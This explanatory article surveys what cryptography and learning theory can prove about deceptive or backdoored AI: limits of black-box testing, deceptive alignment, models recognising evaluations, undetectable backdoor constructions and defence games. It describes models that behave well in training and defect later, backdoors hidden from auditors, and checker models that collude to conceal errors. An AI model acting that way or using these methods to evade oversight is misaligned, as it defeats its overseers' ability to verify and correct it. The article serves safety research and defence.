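# Provable guarantees against deceptive or malicious AI: what cryptography and learning theory offer

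## What does it mean to prove something about an AI system that may be deceiving us?

A provable guarantee about an AI system is a theorem that the system has some property if stated assumptions hold. Cryptographers have such theorems for encryption, and statisticians have them for inference from samples, but developers of large AI models mostly work without them. A modern model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights so that the model's outputs score well on examples. Nobody specifies the resulting behaviour line by line or can yet reliably determine it from the weights, so developers judge a model mainly by testing it.

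Testing can miss harmful behaviour that a model rarely shows. Someone with access to the training process may have planted a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour on certain inputs, called triggers, and almost nowhere else. Training may also produce hidden behaviour that no one intended. Two fields can help with this problem, though both were developed for other purposes. Cryptography is the study of systems that must stay secure against a determined adversary, and learning theory is the study of what one can infer from a limited number of samples.

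### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in a million, and an evaluator tries 10,000 random inputs. The chance that every test misses the bad inputs is 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. In general, for a failure rate ε and m independent tests, the chance of missing every failure is (1 − ε)^m. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, derives from this formula that an evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests to keep that chance below η. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, a 95% chance of detecting a failure takes 2,996 tests, and a 99% chance takes 4,606. At one in a million, a 95% chance takes about three million.

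In practice the evaluator does not know the failure rate ε, only that the model passed every test. Setting (1 − ε)^10,000 equal to 0.05 gives ε ≈ 0.0003, so ten thousand tests without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the model fails on less than 0.03% of inputs. A service that answers a hundred million requests a day could still fail up to about 30,000 times daily.

Even this modest bound holds only if the deployment inputs resemble the test inputs and the model cannot tell the two apart. Srivastava illustrates a failure of the first condition with a self-driving car that is tested on little snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. He then considers two models, one safe and one unsafe, whose outputs are identical except on triggers. Let triggers have frequency ε in testing and δ in deployment, and let L be the gap in average loss, on a scale from 0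 to 1, between triggers and other inputs. Any method of estimating deployment risk from m random tests has an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for at least one of the two models. With 10,000 tests, ε at one in a million, and δ and L both equal to 1, the expected error is at least about 0.25 on a risk scale of 0 to 1, because the two models produce the same test record 99 times in 100. The theorem assumes that the evaluator has no sample of real deployment inputs, so an evaluator who can monitor live traffic is in a better position.

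More tests cannot show how a model will behave after its next update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves this for evaluators with black-box access, who can query a model but not read its weights or code. Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function, because some weights cancel out in the output. Those weights still affect how training changes the others, so a harmless update may trigger bad behaviour in one network and leave the other unchanged. No amount of querying before the update can tell the two apart. The theorem proves that such networks exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

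### Deceptive alignment

The second condition fails in deceptive alignment, a scenario that gives this subject much of its urgency. A deceptively aligned model behaves as wanted in training to avoid being changed, and would act otherwise once it is safe to do so. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term, when the phenomenon was still hypothetical, and described when such deception would serve the model's objective. That objective must extend beyond the current round of training. The model must also have information about the training process, in particular that poor scores lead to modification, and some prospect that training will end.

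In the paper's toy example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid for five episodes. The designers intend it to go to corner A, but its actual objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The designers can modify the agent only during training, after each of the first two episodes. If it goes to B in the first episode, they correct it, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes and then switches, it reaches B three times. The second strategy serves the agent's own objective better, and throughout training the agent does what the designers intended.

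The arithmetic of rare failures doesn't apply to this agent, because it never fails in training and always fails afterwards. A million training episodes would show no more failures than two would. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the theory of software testing to make the general point that even exhaustive tests within one regime may not distinguish between hypotheses that agree there but differ elsewhere.

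Whether present models could carry out such a strategy depends partly on whether they can recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413) or real use (333). They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three proprietary families.

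These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked directly. They do not show that any model looks for signs of a test unprompted, or behaves differently when it finds them. The deployment transcripts also came from public collections that match no company's real traffic, and Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly. The link between recognition and behaviour has some experimental support, since they cite earlier work in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals associated with test awareness. Imperfect recognition does not make the 0.03% bound reliable, because a deceptive model could choose to misbehave only when the signs of deployment were strongest.

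### The form of a guarantee

Cryptographers have faced a similar difficulty for decades, since nobody can test a cipher against every attack that might be invented. MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), a course by Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, proposes applying their method to AI. Cryptographers define the task, model the adversary, define what would make a solution secure, build the solution, and prove that it is secure if an explicit assumption holds.

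A guarantee of this kind has four parts. The threat model specifies who the adversary is, what it can choose and compute, and what the defender can see. The property is what should hold, and the assumption is what the proof takes for granted. The theorem is that the property holds under the threat model if the assumption is true. For encryption, the adversary might be any feasible computation that has access to the ciphertext but not the key. The property is that the adversary cannot tell which of two messages was encrypted, and the assumption is that a certain mathematical problem is infeasible to solve. The clean test record can be described in the same way, with a failure rate below 0.03% as the property and the assumption that deployment looks like testing to the model. A deceptive model violates that assumption, so the theorem is still true but no longer applies.

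For AI systems, the property to be proved is usually the hardest part to write down. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, define security as a game between a system and an adversary. Flags specify whether the adversary can see the model, add to the training data, tamper with the context at the time of use, or query the model freely. A rule accepts or rejects each combination of prompt, context and result. The system is secure if no feasible adversary can raise the chance of a rejected result more than a small stated amount above the rate without interference. The rule stands in for "helpful and harmless", and a proof in this framework covers only what the rule covers. Villa and colleagues concede that for general-purpose systems neither correctness nor usefulness has an algorithmic definition.

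### What samples can establish

Learning theory supplies theorems about the step from examples to a general rule. MIT's *Lecture 5* (2026), from the same course, opens the matter with a small table. An unknown function takes four yes-or-no features and returns 0 or 1. There are 16 possible inputs, and so 2^16, or 65,536, possible functions. The learner sees seven labelled examples:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | output |
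|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nine inputs remain unseen, so 2^9 = 512 functions still fit the data. On any unseen input, half of these return 1 and half return 0. Without some restriction on the candidate functions, the learner can infer nothing about new cases from the data.

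Now suppose the learner considers only rules that require certain features to have certain values. Each rule can require a feature to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, which makes 3^4, or 81, rules. Only one of them fits all seven examples: output 1 exactly when x4 is 1 and x2 is 0. The data could not single out this rule without the restriction. But relying on the restriction means assuming that the true function, or something close to it, is among the rules the learner considers, which learning theorists call realizability. If the true function is one of the other 511, the learner may be confidently wrong.

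Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning makes the general claim precise. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of functions if, given enough random inputs from a distribution D, correctly labeled by a function f in the class, it returns, with probability at least 1 − η, a function that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. It must do this for every f in the class, every D, and every ε and η above zero. Efficient learning also requires the number of samples and the running time to be polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/η.

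For a finite class, the test-counting formula gives the number of samples needed. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε fits all m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If there are K hypotheses, the chance that any bad one fits them all is at most K(1 − ε)^m, which falls below η once m reaches (ln K + ln(1/η))/ε. This number grows only logarithmically with K. With 100 features there are 3^100 rules of the kind above, more than 10^47, but about 11,300 examples are enough to get within 1% error at 95% confidence.

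Many classes are infinite, and for these the VC dimension replaces ln K. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that output 1 for every number above some threshold can label a single point either way, but they can never label the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that output 1 inside an interval have VC dimension 2, since they cannot label the outer two of three points 1 and the middle one 0. The unrestricted class on four features has VC dimension 16, equal to the number of possible inputs, which restates the failure in the table. For a class of VC dimension d, the best learners need a number of samples proportional to (d + ln(1/η))/ε when some hypothesis in the class is exactly right. When none is, and the learner only aims to come within ε of the best available hypothesis, ε² replaces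 ε in the denominator.

PAC learning gives an average-case guarantee over inputs drawn from D, in which the error is the fraction of inputs the function gets wrong, weighted by how often D produces them. A function with hidden behaviour can therefore meet the definition if it agrees with the target everywhere except on triggers that together make up less than ε of D, even if every trigger leads to disaster. A worst-case guarantee would instead cover every input, or every input that a specified adversary can produce. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, treats the gap between these guarantees as the one to close, because several proposed training methods come with proofs that a model is honest in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, and in a high-stakes setting a single one of the remaining cases could be enough to cause large-scale harm.

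### What computation can hide

Cryptographic guarantees hold against every strategy an adversary might use, provided its computing power is limited. *Lecture 4* (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT session, gives the standard definitions. A feasible computation is a randomised algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter n, such as the length of a key. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it falls below 1/n^c once n is large enough, so 2^−n is negligible but 1/n^100 is not. These definitions describe what happens as n grows, so a particular key length needs a separate estimate of how much computation an attack would take.

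A one-way function f is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. That is, if x is chosen at random, any feasible algorithm given f(x) has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Squaring modulo N, where N is the product of two large secret primes, is believed to be one-way. It maps x to the remainder of x² after division by N.

That belief rests on a reduction, a proof that breaking a scheme would also solve a problem believed to be infeasible. Here the problem is factoring N. As a small example, suppose N = 77 and we choose x = 9 at random. Its square is 81, which is 4 modulo 77. We give the 4 to the supposed inverting algorithm. Four numbers have this square: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The algorithm receives only the 4, which doesn't reveal which of them we chose, so half the time it returns 2 or 75. If it returns 2, then 9 − 2 = 7, which is a factor of 77. If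 it returns 75, the difference is 66, which shares the factor 11 with 77. An algorithm that inverts the function with probability p therefore factors N with probability p/2 per attempt. The proof covers every inverting algorithm, including any not yet discovered.

The guarantee remains conditional, since no one has proved that factoring is infeasible or that any one-way function exists. As Moraitaki and Pulling note, proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. The converse is not known, because P ≠ NP concerns the hardest instances of a problem, whereas cryptography needs random instances to be hard.

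Computational indistinguishability extends the same idea to comparisons. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible algorithm can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. This means that the algorithm's probability of outputting "yes" differs only negligibly between the two sources. A pseudorandom function has a short secret key and is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random function, even when the algorithm can query it on inputs of its choice. MIT's *Lecture 5* derives pseudorandom functions from one-way functions through a chain of reductions, so either both exist or neither does.

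Reductions can also prove that something cannot be done. The same lecture uses one to show that, if one-way functions exist, no feasible algorithm can PAC-learn the class of pseudorandom functions. If such a learner existed, we could give it labelled samples from a mystery function and check its hypothesis on fresh inputs. The hypothesis would be right nearly every time if the function were pseudorandom, but only about half the time if it were truly random, because the earlier values carry no information about the new ones. The learner could therefore tell pseudorandom functions from truly random ones, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out.

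With a 256-bit key, the class has 2^256 members, and by the formula above, about 18,000 samples are enough to determine the function to within 1% error at 95% confidence. But finding that function from the samples is computationally infeasible. Cryptographers can also use this gap between what the data determine and what anyone can compute from them to build undetectable backdoors into some models.

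An impossibility theorem has the same four parts as a guarantee and deserves the same scrutiny. Srivastava gives one for testing. Each input is a pair (x, π), and the model misbehaves exactly when f(π) = x. Here f is a one-way function with a secret index and a trapdoor, which is information that makes f easy to invert. A random test hits a trigger with probability 2^−n, but whoever holds the trapdoor can make every deployment input a trigger. Srivastava stresses that the tester must be unable to compute f, since otherwise it could pick any π and query (f(π), π).

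That condition is not quite enough, because a one-way function is hard to invert but can still have values that are easy to guess. The RSA function, a standard trapdoor candidate, maps 1 to 1 whatever its key, so a tester could query (1, 1) and trigger the behaviour at once. The argument works if f is instead a pseudorandom function whose key is given to the deployment side. Even then, the result applies only to testers who query the model, and leaves open what someone could learn by reading the weights. The MIT course treats impossibility results as prompts to weaken the definition of security, limit the adversary further, or look for a new assumption.

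Some guarantees concern a single claim rather than a whole system. A powerful but untrusted prover makes the claim, and a weaker verifier checks it. Completeness means that the prover can convince the verifier of true claims. Soundness means that the verifier rejects false claims with high probability, whatever the prover does. For the claim that 77 is not prime, the proof is the number 7 and the check is one division. Every composite number has such a proof and no prime does, so even a very capable prover cannot get a false claim past this check. Interactive proofs let the verifier ask the prover random questions, which extends the idea to claims without such a short proof.

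In MIT's version for AI models, completeness need only hold for most questions from some distribution, but soundness must hold for every question, with the verifier's own coin flips as the only source of error. A prover therefore gains nothing by recognising that it is being examined. The 95% in a test report, by contrast, depends on which inputs the model receives in use and on the model not noticing the test.

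## Who is the adversary, and what is it assumed to be able to do?

A security theorem protects against everything its threat model allows and nothing else. In the talk *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan asks what access an adversary has, what its goals are, and how its success is measured. The adversary need not be a person. A proof covers every choice open to the adversary, so if those choices include a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it, the proof covers that model too.

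### Six adversaries

A dishonest training company has the most freedom. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which the US tax authority hires such a company to build a model that flags fraudulent tax returns. The model is 90% accurate, and the authority approves any return it doesn't flag. The company could build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. It could also make the model react to tiny changes in a return, and charge tax evaders for making the right ones. The company controls the training data, the randomness used in training, the final weights and, through its customers, some of the inputs.

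A data poisoner can do less. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers an attacker with a secret rule that separates triggers from other inputs. The attacker may choose the distribution of training examples, but the rule can affect the model only through their labels, not through the network's design, its starting weights or the random choices made in training.

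Because of this restriction, a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct any rule the poisoner can install. If the poisoner needs 10,000 labelled examples to install a rule, a defender with 10,000 examples from the same distribution, each marked as a trigger or not, can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that applies the rule within the same error limits. The poisoner also cannot install a rule that is infeasible to learn from examples, such as a pseudorandom function with a secret key.

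Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible, both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, and Kaneko concedes that access to the weights doesn't supply them. It covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It also doesn't cover attackers who can set the weights or the training randomness, the two methods that existing cryptographic backdoors use.

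A malicious user cannot influence training and chooses only the model's inputs, often after seeing its answers to earlier ones. The defender is usually the operator, who can see everything about the model but does not know the user's intentions.

The other adversaries are AI systems or parts of them. A deceptively aligned model doesn't choose its data or weights, but its computation determines which inputs it misbehaves on. A malign hypothesis is one of many candidates in a learner that gives more weight to hypotheses that have predicted well. It gains weight by predicting well, then makes a wrong prediction when doing so causes harm. Several models may also act together, for example when a model assigned to check another's work helps conceal the other's errors.

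| Adversary | What it chooses | What limits its computation | What the defender sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest training company | Training data, training randomness and weights; sometimes later inputs | Feasible computation in most cryptographic results; nothing in some defence theorems | The finished model, through queries or its weights; sometimes trustworthy labelled data |
| Data poisoner | Some training examples, or only their labels and distribution | Feasible computation | The weights and training procedure; in some theorems, labelled triggers |
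| Malicious user | Inputs, often in response to earlier answers | Feasible computation and the number of queries | The whole model and every input and output |
| Deceptively aligned model | Its outputs, and so the inputs on which it misbehaves | The size of its network and the time it has to answer | Weights and inputs, and possibly a full record of training |
| Malign hypothesis | Its predictions, and so the moment of a harmful one | Often nothing; its initial weight in the learner limits its influence instead | Its past predictions and whether they were right |
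| Several models acting together | The combined outputs of all the colluding models | Often nothing; the theorem limits how many collude | Their outputs, but not which of them collude |

"White-box" in the last column does not always mean the same thing. In *SoK* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, a white-box defender sees the weights, the training procedure and the training data. Every defender in that paper, whatever its access, also has a set of clean examples. Kaneko's defender sees the weights and the training procedure, except for the secret rule. Other white-box defenders have a complete description of the model but no clean data and no record of its training. A guarantee for one of these defenders may fail for another who sees less.

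### Who picks the trigger

Two papers from 2024 show how much depends on such choices. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define security by a game about functions that return 0 or 1:

1. The defender fixes a detection strategy, which the attacker knows.
2. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from a given class.
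3. Nature draws the trigger x* at random from D.
4. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
5. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, and must tell which.

The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D, labelled by that function. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ for every D and every f. The attacker has unlimited computing power and may choose, for each trigger, the f* that is worst for the defender. But the probability is an average over triggers, so the strategy may fail on some triggers if they are rare enough.

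The game would be hopeless for the defender if the attacker also chose the trigger. As the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains, the attacker could take two functions that agree on most inputs and choose an input where they differ as the trigger. Either function could be the original, so the defender would have no basis for saying which one had been tampered with.

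Christiano and colleagues give an example in which defense becomes impossible if the attacker sees the trigger x* before choosing the original function f. Take the functions that return 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others, with 2^20 (about a million) possible inputs. After seeing x*, the attacker chooses the function that returns 1 on x* as the original, and one that returns 1 on some other random input as the backdoored function. The two functions differ on only two inputs. Whichever function and input the defender receives, it sees a function with its single 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input. The defender therefore can't do better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power, although this class has a VC dimension of only 1.

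Under the actual rules, which differ only in the order of two steps, the same class is easy to defend. The attacker must commit to f before the random trigger is drawn, so f almost certainly returns 0 at the trigger. The backdoored function has to return 1 there, and only one function in the class does. So the defender rejects whenever the function returns 1 on the given input, and loses about one game in a million.

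Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker supply any model that is accurate enough on average and choose the input x* on which the defender needs an answer. Nature chooses the distribution of inputs and correct labels from a known family. The defender must produce a "canonical" label for x*, which depends on nature's distribution and hardly at all on the attacker's model. It doesn't have to decide whether anyone tampered with the model.

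| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the distribution | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input | Chance | The attacker |
| Correct labels | Match some function in the class exactly | May be noisy |
| Defender's access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
| Correctly labelled samples | None | Available in some constructions |
| What the defender must do | Recognise a trigger | Give a canonical label |

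For each distribution, the definition fixes an ideal set of answers before the attacker supplies a model. The defender's output must be close to this ideal for every sufficiently accurate model and, in the version that handles one input at a time, for every input x*. The defender may fail only with negligible probability over the random numbers and samples it draws afterwards.

The one-in-a-million functions also show that this defender's canonical answers can be wrong. If the correct label is 1 for a single input and 0 for all the others, a defender can ignore the supplied model and always answer 0. These answers meet the definition because they are accurate on average and no attacker can influence them. But if the single 1 marks the return that the tax authority most needs to examine, the defender misses it every time.

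Goldwasser and colleagues identify one security assumption in their approach, that nature's distribution belongs to the stated family. The supplied model must also be accurate, but the defender can check this using a number of random samples proportional to 1/ε₀², where ε₀ is the permitted error rate. The tax authority could run this check on its own audited returns. If the returns and their labels came from the dishonest company instead, the check would prove nothing and the security assumption could fail.

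The secret list of favoured taxpayers fits this second model of the attacker better, because the company chooses whom to favour. The random-trigger game better describes an attacker who must be able to tamper for whichever customer turns up.

### Three kinds of assumption

A threat model includes other assumptions besides limits on what the adversary can choose. The MIT course lists three main kinds that cryptographers rely on: some problems are infeasible to solve, not everyone colludes, and some hardware is trustworthy.

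Learning with errors is another problem that, like factoring, is assumed to be infeasible. The task is to recover a secret list of n numbers from linear equations that contain small random errors. According to the course, the best known algorithms take time exponential in n, even on a quantum computer. If such problems are infeasible, a developer can prevent an AI system without the key from reading encrypted data or forging entries in a signed log.

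*Governable AI* (2025) argues that these guarantees hold however intelligent the adversary is, as long as the assumptions remain valid and the keys do not leak. That is correct, but the paper goes too far in concluding that even an infinitely intelligent AI could only search through all the keys. Known algorithms factor large numbers much faster than that, and a large enough quantum computer would solve all three problems that the paper gives as examples (factoring, discrete logarithms and elliptic-curve computations). A more intelligent adversary cannot get around a hardness assumption that is true, but it might discover that one is false. Because the keys must not leak, the guarantees also do not cover an AI system that can read the server where its operator stores them.

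Computational hardness helps whichever side is hiding something, and that can be the attacker. Encryption hides a user's data from the company training a model, but Christiano and colleagues use cryptographic assumptions to show that an attacker can also hide a backdoor trigger from any efficient defender.

If collusion is limited, a secret can be protected without assuming that any computational problem is hard. Suppose an operator wants to divide a secret digit, 7, between two parties. It draws a random digit, say 4, gives it to one party, and gives 3 to the other, because 4 + 3 = 7. (If the sum exceeds 9, only its last digit counts.) Each party sees a uniformly random digit and learns nothing about the secret, however much it computes, but together they can recover it by adding their digits. With more parties, a theorem may assume, for example, that fewer than a third collude. It must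 also specify how the colluding parties behave. They may deviate in any way, follow the rules while trying to learn more than they should, or use bad randomness.

For AI systems, the parties could be models that check one another. Two copies of the same model are a poor choice because they share any backdoor and respond to the same triggers. Models from different developers look more independent, but they may have learned from much of the same data. Using several models therefore does not guarantee that they are independent, and the assumed limit on collusion needs a separate justification.

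Trusted hardware usually means a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that shields a program from the machine's owner and can certify which program ran. The MIT course gives Intel's SGX (2015) and Nvidia's H100 (2023) as examples. It warns of bugs and of side channels, which leak information through physical effects such as timing, and advises against trusting the manufacturers blindly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also covers other ways to obtain a trustworthy computation, including cryptographic methods and replication, in which several machines repeat the work. Replication again requires the assumption that not everyone colludes.

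Trusted hardware can establish that an operator ran the promised model, or that a safety check ran before each action. It does not make the model safe, since it will run a backdoored model in the same way.

Many systems need more than one of these assumptions. In the course's scheme for private training, a company trains a model on encrypted data without decrypting it, and several parties hold shares of the key that decrypts the finished model. The data stay private only if the learning with errors problem is hard and the holders of the key shares do not collude.

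### How well a deceptively aligned model fits

Christiano and colleagues compare f to a fully cooperative model, f* to a deceptive model, and the trigger to an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. The training process corresponds to the attacker. The analogy is imperfect in several ways, some of which favour the defender.

A planted backdoor can depend on a key that only the attacker has, but when a deceptive model emerges from ordinary training, no attacker holds such a key. The model's weights, its inputs and any random numbers drawn while it runs determine its behaviour, and the developer can record all of them. The behaviour may still be hidden in practice, because the developer can read the weights without understanding them. Critics of the analogy between the two cases object that no cryptographer designs the model in ordinary training, though *Why Safety Probes Catch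 Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) hypothesises that standard safety training can take on the adversary's role.

The developer can also watch the whole training process. In Christiano and colleagues' construction, a defender who had the secret key used to build the backdoored function could easily detect the trigger. They suggest that a training record might help in a similar way against a deceptive model, but they do not prove that such a record contains anything as useful as a key.

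Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy fails because the trigger is random. A deceptive model misbehaves when its reasoning indicates that it is safe to do so, and those occasions need not be random. Goldwasser and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it can cover every input, whatever triggers the misbehavior. But it requires correct labels that exist independently of the model. Whether a tax return is fraudulent does not depend on the model's output, but a request to write a business plan has no single correct answer. The definition also treats the model as a fixed function of its input, so an agent that keeps notes between tasks fits only if those notes count as part of the input.

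The random-trigger game also lets the attacker know the detection strategy. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a standard rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except the key. The rule is prudent for AI models too, because a model may have learned about published defences from its training data. But the model's weights cannot contain random numbers that the defender draws after training ends. The defences of Goldwasser and colleagues depend on such numbers because they query the model at random points.

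In other ways the defender knows more about a model than it could know about a human attacker. A developer can restart a model from the same state and replay it with the same random numbers. Kaneko similarly notes that a defender facing a poisoned model can reproduce any randomness the attacker could rely on. *AgentCrypt* (2025) more cautiously lets the adversary choose the random numbers used to generate an agent's outputs. The adversary then has complete control over the language model, but none over the fixed program code that checks what goes in and out. A proof under this threat model covers even the agent's worst possible output and needs no theory of the model's motives, but it applies only to properties that the fixed code can check.

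According to the Alignment Research Center, an unconstrained adversary always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic. The center proposes several alternatives to the random trigger. One would limit how much computation the adversary can use. Another would let the adversary choose the trigger, but only from inputs that meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. A third would show the defender every step of the adversary's computation, which comes closest to the position of a developer who has kept a complete record of training.

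## Can inspecting a finished model rule out hidden behaviour?

An auditor can query a trained model, read its weights and sometimes examine its training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can reliably tell tampered models from honest ones in general, so an inspection before release is not enough to rule out tampering.

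In their example, which resembles the tax authority one, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides loan applications. The company could keep a secret way to get any application approved, such as slightly changing the requested amount.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one takes labelled examples from a distribution D and returns a model. The dishonest one also takes such examples, but returns a secret key along with the model, which lets the key's holder flip the model's answer by slightly changing the input. The backdoor is undetectable with respect to the honest procedure if, for every D, the models from the two procedures are computationally indistinguishable.

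A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no feasible algorithm that can only query the model can tell backdoored models from honest ones more than negligibly better than by guessing. It is white-box undetectable if this is true even for algorithms that receive the complete architecture and weights. If an auditor's test passes 99% of honest models, it also passes 99% of models with an undetectable backdoor, give or take a negligible amount. A test that rejects half of the backdoored models would also reject about half of the honest ones.

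Accuracy checks can't reveal the dishonest procedure either, because it produces accurate models whenever the honest one does. Triggers must therefore be vanishingly rare in D.

### What the 2022 theorems cover

If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that nobody can feasibly find without a secret key. Detecting the backdoor through queries would require finding such an input, which is infeasible if one-way functions exist.

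Goldwasser and colleagues say that, under this theorem, someone who examines the model's weights may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. But even that person could not feasibly find a trigger, and known triggers would not help anyone make new ones.

Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* illustrates the two kinds of access with two customers. One has no expertise in machine learning and can only try out the finished model. The other knows exactly which model and training procedure it wants but lacks the computing power to run them, and it will examine the result closely. The white-box theorems concern the second customer.

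The main white-box theorem covers random Fourier feature networks, which have a single hidden layer of units that compute cosines. The layer's incoming weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only its outgoing weights. For every data distribution and every ε > 0, such networks have a white-box undetectable backdoor that can be activated by changing at most d^ε of the d numbers in an input. The theorem assumes that at least one of two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is infeasible even for a quantum computer. Only the hardest instances need to be infeasible, because the proof shows how to turn a detector that works on random models into an algorithm that works on every lattice.

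A similar theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, meaning that nobody can feasibly find a group of mutually connected points that someone has hidden in a large random graph.

In both cases the dishonest company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a general detector would break the assumption. Under that assumption, it is infeasible to tell whether a list of numbers is properly random or comes from the tampered source. But we could train a model with the list and give that model to the detector. If the detector did noticeably better than guessing, we could use its verdict to identify the source of the numbers equally well.

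Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the cosine result. An outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial changes to inputs that are even more effective than the key holder's, so the backdoor, though still undetectable, gives the dishonest company no special power. The outsider's search must also succeed on honestly trained networks of this kind, since otherwise it would detect the backdoor. The bank would therefore be vulnerable to these attacks even if the company were honest.

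### How far the theorems reach towards modern models

Modern networks have many layers, and training usually adjusts all of their weights. According to Quanta Magazine, this could erase any pattern hidden in the initial random numbers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box results apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, lists an open question in its research agenda *Information Theory and Cryptography*: whether undetectable backdoors can exist in networks with less special structure than the cosine units provide.

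*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a much wider range of models. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no feasible algorithm can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was the original. But Bogdanov and colleagues observe that the technique is far from practical and that the honest models in this result must also contain obfuscated programs. A customer who expects ordinary weights would immediately notice something unusual.

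Other constructions come with weaker claims. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for language models that no feasible algorithm can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights. But the construction does not fully hide the backdoor's presence, so an auditor might find grounds to reject the model without seeing it misbehave.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a white-box result for deep networks under three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that reduces n input numbers to a smaller number m. The remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as in a digital image. The hidden behaviour differs from the 2022 paper's. With the key, one can find, for any input, a different input to which the model responds in almost the same way. Without the key, no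 feasible algorithm can find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close. Someone could use such pairs to make a sensitive system miss a case it should flag, or flag one it should ignore.

This backdoor is almost undetectable, even to an auditor with unlimited computing power, but only if the first layer compresses its input drastically. If the layer reduces n numbers to m, the rates at which any test passes honest and backdoored models can differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that reduces 10,000 numbers to 100, that is 0.1, or ten percentage points. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an efficient test that roughly achieves this difference, so an auditor who received many models from the same company could accumulate evidence of tampering.

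| Result | Models covered | Assumption | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any training procedure | One-way functions exist | The backdoor may be visible in the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | One hidden layer of cosine units, with fixed random input weights | At least one of two lattice problems is infeasible | Outsiders can find equally effective changes to inputs |
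| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | One hidden layer of ReLU units, with random input weights | The planted clique problem is infeasible | Covers only this simple kind of network |
| *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, white-box | Arbitrary networks, including language models, in obfuscated form | Indistinguishability obfuscation, among others | Honest models must be obfuscated too |
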